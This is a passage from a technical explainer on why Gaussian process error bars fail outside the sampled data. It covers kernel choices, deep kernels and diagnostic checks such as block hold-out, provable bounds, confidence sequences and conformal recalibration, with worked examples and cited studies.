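The fitted magnitude was 0.51 ppm per square root of a year for the Brownian part and 0.0014, in its own units, for the smoothest part. The middle part's magnitude went to zero, so it adds nothing to the forecast or its uncertainty. These magnitudes determine how much standard deviation the future randomness adds.

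| Years ahead | Brownian part (ppm) | Smoothest part (ppm) | Both (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 31 | 32 |

The Brownian part contributes most of the uncertainty for the first few decades and very little after that. Over a century, the smoothest part contributes the most, because it lets the growth rate itself accelerate or slow. The table leaves out the uncertainty about present conditions. Rasmussen put the growth rate in June 2025 at 2.68 ppm a year, with a standard deviation of 0.14, which contributes a standard deviation of about 1.4 ppm after ten years.

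The July 2025 forecast was that the concentration would reach 450 ppm by October 2033, give or take 17 months. At recent growth rates, the concentration rises about 4 ppm in 17 months. Treating that as two standard deviations gives a standard deviation of 2 ppm, which is roughly the total from the two sources of uncertainty above.

One year of new data can be compared with the forecast. NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2026) lists 429.61 ppm for June 2025 and 431.44 ppm for June 2026, a rise of 1.83 ppm. Comparing the same month removes most of the seasonal cycle. The rise is about 1.4 standard deviations below the forecast, after allowing for a year of Brownian motion, the noise in both months and uncertainty about the growth rate. A difference of this size is not unusual. The latest values are still provisional.

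A single year is a weak test of a model meant to forecast decades. Rasmussen also chose this structure in 2024, when the two decades of data that contradicted the 2006 forecast were already on record, so the model's fit to them isn't evidence that it forecasts well. The model doesn't include emissions. It assumes that future changes in growth will be similar in size to past ones, and a rapid end to fossil-fuel burning would be unlike anything in its data. Rasmussen says the forecast holds unless the world takes drastic and immediate action.

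### Learning the kernel from the data

Instead of assembling a kernel by hand, a user can try to learn its shape. The spectral density completely determines any kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs. Andrew Wilson and Ryan Adams proposed in 2013 to model that density as a sum of bell curves. For one input, the result is the spectral mixture kernel:

k(d) = Σ_q w_q exp(−2π² v_q d²) cos(2π μ_q d),

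where d is the difference between the inputs. Component q has variance w_q and frequency μ_q, and v_q is the width of its bell curve. A narrow bell gives a wave that keeps its rhythm for a long time, and a component with frequency zero is a squared-exponential kernel. With enough components, the formula can approximate almost any kernel of this type.

Wilson and Adams also used the Mauna Loa record, training on the first 200 months and forecasting the next 301, about 25 years. Forecasts with their learned kernel followed both the rise and the seasons, whereas those with a squared-exponential kernel returned to the prior mean. Their kernel learned from the data the yearly cycle that Rasmussen and Williams had built into theirs.

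Far enough from the data, though, the spectral mixture kernel behaves like the squared-exponential kernel. Each component contains a squared-exponential factor with lengthscale 1/(2π√v_q). Once all these factors have decayed, the predictive mean returns to the prior mean and the variance to the sum of the w_q. The spectral density also falls fast enough to make the kernel analytic, so narrow error bars can still occur outside dense, precise data.

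Before that point, the kernel has to approximate trends with sine waves. Over ten units around its centre, a sine wave with a period of 80 and an amplitude of 12.7 differs from a straight line of slope 1 by at most 0.13, which modest noise would hide. At 25 units from the centre, the line is at 25, while the wave has passed its peak and is at 11.8. Data from only those ten units can't distinguish the two, so the forecast depends on which low frequency the fit happened to find.

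Spectral mixture kernels are hard to fit because each component adds three hyperparameters and the likelihood has many peaks, so a component that starts at the wrong frequency may never reach the right one. In 2021, Simpson, Lalchand and Rasmussen averaged over the hyperparameters with a sampler designed for distributions with many peaks, which substantially improved the prediction intervals on time series and two-dimensional data. Averaging helps account for uncertainty about which frequencies are present, but it still assumes that the unseen region contains the same frequencies as the sample.

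### Neural networks in front of the kernel

Deep kernel learning goes further and learns the inputs to the kernel. A neural network g turns each input x into a list of numbers, called features, and the squared-exponential kernel compares the features:

k(x, x') = σ_f² exp(−½ |g(x) − g(x')|²).

The user fits the weights of the network g together with the other hyperparameters, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood. Automatic relevance determination is the simplest case, in which g only divides each input by its lengthscale. A neural network can also transform the inputs nonlinearly, which helps a lot with images and other data for which the distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of similarity.

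The error bars now depend on distance between features, and a network can give very different inputs nearly the same features. Suppose there is one input, x, with the feature tanh(x), which flattens out at 1, and the training data are noise-free and run from x = −3 to x = 3. The feature is 0.995 at x = 3 and 1.000 at x = 100, a difference of 0.005. The model therefore predicts nearly the same value at 100, or at a million, as at 3, with a standard deviation of at most 0.005σ_f.

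Networks without flattening functions can also merge inputs. If the only feature is x₁ + x₂, the points (1, 9) and (5, 5) both become 10. In the diagonal example, the model would then predict 5 at (1, 9) with an error bar of zero. An infinite lengthscale causes the same problem, but here it can occur along any direction or curve on which the network's features stay constant.

The fitting encourages such merging. Write the covariance matrix of the observations as σ_f²R, where R includes the noise relative to σ_f². For any network, the best σ_f² makes the data-fit term of the log marginal likelihood equal to −n/2, where n is the number of observations. What remains, apart from constants, is

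−½ (n log σ_f² + log|R|).

The network can raise this by drawing training points together, which makes |R| small, as long as σ_f² does not have to grow too much to explain the differences in output. Two or three lengthscales give little freedom to do this, but a network with thousands of weights can draw together points that should not be treated as similar.

In "The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning" (2021), Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk traced this mechanism. On standard regression and image datasets, they found that the resulting overfitting could be worse than that of an ordinary, non-Bayesian neural network. Training on small random batches of data reduced the overfitting. A fully Bayesian treatment of the network's weights fixed the overfitting and did better than both ordinary networks and ordinary Gaussian processes, but it required much more computation. They mainly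 tested on data similar to the training data, where the failure is easier to measure than it is far from the training data.

Other work constrains the network so that it can't shrink the distance between two inputs below a fixed fraction of the original. An input far from all the training data then has features far from theirs, so its error bar widens as it would in an ordinary model. This rules out the tanh example and the merging of (1, 9) with (5, 5).

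It also limits the network's ability to ignore irrelevant differences between inputs, and that ability is much of the reason for using a network. The squared-exponential kernel can still give narrow error bars between and beyond tightly packed features. A Matérn kernel on the features would prevent this, because its variance cannot vanish at a distance from the data. But this works only if the network keeps distant inputs apart.

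## How can a user find out whether a prediction is beyond the model's reach?

A Gaussian process's output doesn't show whether a query needs extrapolation, but three checks can. The fastest takes seconds and the slowest requires several refits, so it makes sense to run them in that order.

### Distance from the data, measured two ways

A user can start by measuring the distance, in lengthscales, from the query to the nearest training point. Past about one lengthscale, the model usually stops continuing a trend, and past three it mostly returns the prior.

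A small distance is reassuring only if the lengthscales are right, so a user can also compute the distance with each input divided by its observed range instead of its lengthscale. The table gives both distances for three earlier examples. The simulator is the one with seven runs, whose output was assumed to depend on input 2 only when input 2 is above 1.

| Query | Distance in lengthscales | Distance in observed ranges | Error in standard deviations |
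|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, at input 2 = 5 | 0.08 | 5.1 | over 40 |
| Heating demand, at x = −2 | 1.5 | 3 | 58 |
| Straight line, at x = 30 | 6.7 | 2 | 8.3 |

When distance is measured in lengthscales, the simulator query looks like interpolation, because the fit gave input 2 a very long lengthscale. The second measure ignores lengthscales and uses each input's range in the training data, so it shows that the query is an extrapolation. If an input never varied in training, its range is zero and any change in it counts as infinitely far, which is the right warning.

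Scaling distances by each input's range can fail when inputs are correlated. In the diagonal example, the point (1, 9) is only 0.57 ranges from the nearest training point. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* suggests a fixed threshold on a kernel-based distance or on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlation. If the training points were scattered around the diagonal so that x₁ − x₂ had a standard deviation of 0.5, (1, 9) would be at least 16 standard deviations out. But the Mahalanobis distance is measured from the centre of the data, so it doesn't detect a gap in the middle. With many inputs, nearly every new point is far from its nearest neighbour, so it is fairer to compare that distance with the distances between training points and their own nearest neighbours.

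Distance from the training inputs cannot reveal a change in the relationship between inputs and output. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested twelve ways of producing 95% intervals on seven datasets. For one dataset, from a low-cost air-quality sensor, the models trained on readings from before December and predicted the winter values. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the training range, yet the Gaussian process intervals contained only about 71% of the true values. Winter conditions and an ageing sensor had changed how the readings related to the true values.

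### Refitting with other lengthscales and another kernel

The next check is how much the error bar at the query changes under other settings that fit the data about as well. By a common convention, a lengthscale is plausible if its log marginal likelihood is within about 2 of the maximum, which makes the data at least about a seventh as probable as under the best value. The user should try the shortest and longest plausible lengthscales for each input, especially inputs where the two distances disagree. If the standard deviation runs from 0.99 to 0.02, as it did for the input seen only between 0 and 1, the data have not determined it.

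A user can then replace the squared-exponential kernel with a Matérn one. In the earlier example with f(0) = 0 and f(0.5) = 0.5, this change, with a Matérn kernel of order 3/2, raised the standard deviation at x = 1.5 from 0.66 to 0.86.

That comparison still understates the risk, because a user who keeps the squared-exponential model also keeps its weights on the data, which are wrong if the Matérn kernel is right. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, gives the formula for the actual error. If w is the list of weights from the user's kernel, and starred quantities come from the rival kernel, the expected squared error is

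k\*(x, x) + wᵀ (K\* + σ_n² I) w − 2 wᵀ k\*_n(x).

In the example, the squared-exponential weights are −0.95 and 1.45, and the formula gives a typical error of 0.97. So if the Matérn kernel is right, the stated 0.66 is about a third too small. The formula requires a second covariance matrix but no refitting.

In the hardest test by Lawal and colleagues, models predicted beyond the sampled range of one input. Replacing the Gaussian process's squared-exponential kernel with one chosen by validation, usually a Matérn, raised its coverage from 8% to 48% on a dataset about heating buildings. On a dataset about ship engines, the same change lowered coverage from 100% to 80%, but the intervals with 100% coverage were twice as wide as the full range of the output, too wide to be useful. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several kernels, because validation on data from the sampled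 region could not show which would extrapolate better.

If the answers disagree, the error bar depends on an untested choice. The user learns much less from agreement, because all the candidates may have the same fault. For example, on the straight line, a Matérn kernel of order 1/2 with the same settings also predicts 5 ± 3 at x = 30, where the true value is 30.

### Holding out a block at the edge

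The most direct check is to hide some data, predict them, and count how many fall inside the 95% band. For noisy measurements, the band has to include the noise variance. The result depends heavily on which data the user hides.

Suppose the true function is f(x) = x, measured without noise at the whole numbers from 0 to 20. The lengthscale is 1, a value an optimiser may return if it stops too early. The prior mean is the average of the measurements that remain after the hold-out, and σ_f is their standard deviation.

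A user can first hide the points at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, which are spread out as a random draw might spread them. Each has training points one unit away on both sides. The largest error is about 1.2, the predicted standard deviations are about 2.8, and all five values fall well inside the band. The user can then hide the last five points instead and predict them from the points at 0 to 15.

| x | True value | Predictive mean | Standard deviation | Inside the 95% band? |
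|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 11.9 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 17 | 17 | 8.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 18 | 7.6 | 4.6 | No |
| 19 | 19 | 7.5 | 4.6 | No |
| 20 | 20 | 7.5 | 4.6 | No |

Coverage is 100% in the scattered test and 40% in the block test, for the same function and kernel. The scattered test measures interpolation, which this model does well.

The same gap appears in real data. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) predicts non-return rates for tracts, which are small geographical areas. The error of one spatial model was 3.9 percentage points when the held-out tracts were random and 5.0 when they formed contiguous regions. The specification with the lowest error also differed between the two tests, so a user who relied on random tracts would have picked the wrong one for unsampled regions.

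Lawal and colleagues provide the closest published comparison for Gaussian processes with a lengthscale for each input. They split each of seven datasets along a variable that matters in use. For example, they trained on concrete up to 28 days old and predicted the strength of older concrete, or trained on a power plant's cooler hours and tested on its hottest quarter. On average, the Gaussian process's 95% intervals covered 93% of random test points but 70% of points beyond the split. On the heating data, they trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing. At 40% glazing, the true average had risen to 25.4 kWh/m², but the model's average prediction had turned back towards the prior mean, to 21.9. Two of the seven splits, including the one on the sensor data, tested a change of conditions rather than extrapolation.

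Some models pass when tested on held-out regions. *Small area estimation of growing stock timber volume* (2025) fitted stationary Gaussian processes to forest plots in Austria and held out spatial blocks in 20 folds. Coverage stayed close to 95%. But the model had little need to extrapolate, because most of its accuracy came from laser-scanning measurements, which were also available for the held-out blocks. The spatial process added only a modest gain.

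A few held-out points give only a rough estimate of coverage. If the model is correct, one of 20 independent values should fall outside the 95% band on average, and four or more would do so less than 2% of the time. But values in one block are not independent, so misses come in runs. It is better to hold out several blocks, one at each edge, each about as wide as the distance over which the model will have to extrapolate.

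Block hold-out can reject a model, but a model can pass every block test and still fail further from the data. In the heating example, all ten measurements are zero, so the model predicts any hidden one perfectly, yet it fails at x = −2.

### A band that assumes a limit on the function's size

Some methods replace the usual 1.96 standard deviations with a larger multiple and prove that the band contains the truth. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, do this under three assumptions:

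- The true function belongs to the kernel's function space.
- Its size there (its norm) is at most a number B that the user knows.
- The noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function is within β√v(x) of the predictive mean at every x simultaneously, where

β = B + R √(log det(K + λI) − 2 log δ).

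Here λ is the model's noise variance, which may differ from the true noise variance. The first term covers error from having too few points, and the second covers error from noise. The formula holds for λ of at least 1. Fiedler and colleagues extend it to smaller λ, but their proof of this extension uses an inequality in the wrong direction. The standard repair replaces the second term with the larger (R/√λ) √(log det(I + K/λ) − 2 log δ).

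The tests covered 50 random functions of size 2, each with 10,000 simulated datasets of 50 noisy points. For the squared-exponential kernel, β rose from 4.2 at δ = 0.1 to 4.9 at δ = 0.0001, which made the band a little over twice as wide as the usual one. The band always contained the true function, even though the tests used λ = 0.5, which gives a β below the repaired value. All the test points came from the sampled region.

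The theorem does apply outside that region, but there its bound depends almost entirely on B. In the heating example, which has no noise, B would have to be at least 58 to cover the error at x = −2, and nobody could infer that from ten measurements of zero. Besides straight lines, the function space also excludes random draws from the model's own prior, which have infinite size with probability 1. A review, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), describes finding B as a largely unsolved problem and adds that it is unclear how to verify a value from data. Newer work, such as *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026), gives tighter bands but still assumes a known limit on the size.

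### When the model's lengthscale is wrong

The guarantee still holds when the model's lengthscale is too short, provided the user increases B. Every function in the squared-exponential space for a long lengthscale also belongs to the space for a shorter one, since a kernel that allows fast variation also allows slow variation. But the same function has a larger size under the shorter lengthscale. With d inputs, the size can grow by a factor of up to (true lengthscale/model lengthscale)^(d/2), which also appears in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024), so the user has to multiply B by this factor. For one input, a true lengthscale of 0.5 and a model lengthscale of 0.2, the factor is 1.6. For ten inputs with every lengthscale half its true value, it is 32. Fiedler and colleagues leave out this correction and conclude that the band holds without change.

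If the lengthscale is too long, the guarantee fails. Fiedler and colleagues drew functions with a lengthscale of 0.2 and modelled them with 0.5. At δ = 0.01, the band missed part of the function more than 1% of the time for 6 of the 50 functions. At δ = 0.0001, it missed more than 0.01% of the time for 13. When they generated the functions by another standard method, no function exceeded the allowed miss rate. A simulation may therefore find no failures only because it drew easy functions.

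They also prove a wider band for this case, which needs a limit ε on the largest difference between the true kernel and the model's. The band adds nε to the noise variance inside β, where n is the number of observations, then widens the standard deviation and adds a term proportional to the size of the measurements. For lengthscales of 0.2 and 0.5, ε is 0.59, so 50 observations add about 30 to a noise variance of 0.5. The band contained every function in every repetition, but it was about 95 units wide on average. When the signal variance is 1, functions of size 2 stay between −2 and 2, so the assumption about their size alone gives a band 4 units wide.

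*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) computes a confidence region for the hyperparameters and gives error bounds that hold for every setting in it. In benchmarks, these bounds did better than standard and fully Bayesian ones. But the region comes from the same data as the fit, so if an input never varied in that data, the region can only reflect the prior for that input's lengthscale.

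### A band that stays valid under a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas do not assume that the prior is right. Their method produces a confidence sequence, a series of bands with a new one after each observation. With probability at least 95%, all the bands contain the true function, so a user can stop collecting data at any time without losing the guarantee.

For each candidate function f, the method takes the probability density of the data averaged over functions drawn from the prior, and divides it by the density of the data if f is the true function. This ratio starts at 1. If f is the true function, the expected ratio after the next observation equals the current one, whatever the prior, which makes the ratio a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The band keeps every function whose ratio is below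 20, so it has at least a 95% chance of always containing the true function. A bad prior makes the averaged density small, which lowers the ratios and leaves more functions in the band, so the band is wider but the 95% guarantee still holds.

A single data point is enough to show the effect. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and we predict the function's value at the measured input.

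| Observation | Usual 95% band | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| 20 | 17.6 to 18.8 | 13.9 to 26.1 |

The usual band again keeps its width and excludes the surprising observation of 20. The confidence sequence becomes more than five times as wide.

The ratio depends on f only through its values at the measured inputs, so it rules out nothing anywhere else, and the band there is infinitely wide. To get a finite band, the user has to restrict the functions considered. Neiswanger and Ramdas do this with a parameter γ, which sets how strongly the prior constrains the function. At γ = 0 there is no restriction, and as γ grows the band approaches the usual one. They used γ = 0.01. For a point far from all the data, their formulas then give a band that extends at least 25 signal standard deviations on either side of the prior mean, compared with 2 for the usual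 band. This width depends on γ and σ_f, not on evidence about distant points, and a function that keeps rising will eventually leave the band.

In a simulation with a lengthscale three times too long, the confidence sequence was very wide after three observations and narrowed as data arrived. The method needs the right noise model. It began to fail when the real noise was twice the assumed level, and raising the ratio to the power 0.75 gave promising results. When the prior was right, a search using the confidence sequence still found the minimum, but later than one using the ordinary band.

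### Recalibration stops at the edge of the data

A popular fix is to rescale the error bars until they contain the right share of held-out values. Conformal prediction does this by dividing each held-out error by its predicted standard deviation, finding the multiple that covers 95% of these ratios, and using that multiple for new predictions. Its proof of coverage requires the new points to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, as when both come from the same random draw.

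Inside the sampled region, recalibration works well. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) found that all its conformal and related methods gave better coverage than the plain Gaussian process across a set of test functions. Rivera's correction, which also uses held-out errors at observed inputs, improved coverage when the kernel's smoothness was wrong but could overcorrect when it was right.

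**Recalibrating on data from the sampled region doesn't guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates outside it, and can make them worse.** In the straight-line example, the five scattered points all fell within about 0.4 standard deviations of their predictions. A user who recalibrated on them would shrink the band to about a fifth of its width, and all five points in the edge block would then lie outside it.

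Lawal and colleagues found that conformal calibration of the Gaussian process gave 96% coverage on random test points, 75% under the hardest shifts, and 32% on yacht-resistance data at speeds above the training range. One conformal method could return no interval when its calibration data did not resemble the query, and it did so for 98% of points in the five extrapolation datasets. On the concrete data, the few intervals it did return covered only 67% of true values.

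*SteelAgent* (2026) found a similar drop in coverage with a simpler model, ridge regression, on synthetic data in twelve groups. Intervals calibrated on held-out errors covered 90.6% of points when the hold-out was random and 54.3% when it removed two whole groups. The second figure varied by 28.5 percentage points between runs, so one lucky split could have made the intervals look reliable. A model whose errors are equally large everywhere would keep its coverage, but only measurements from the new region can show that the errors are equally large there.

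Lawal and colleagues name three things that can support a decision outside the sampled region: a physical constraint on the function (such as a known limit or a direction in which it must rise), a few new measurements taken there, or a refusal to predict.
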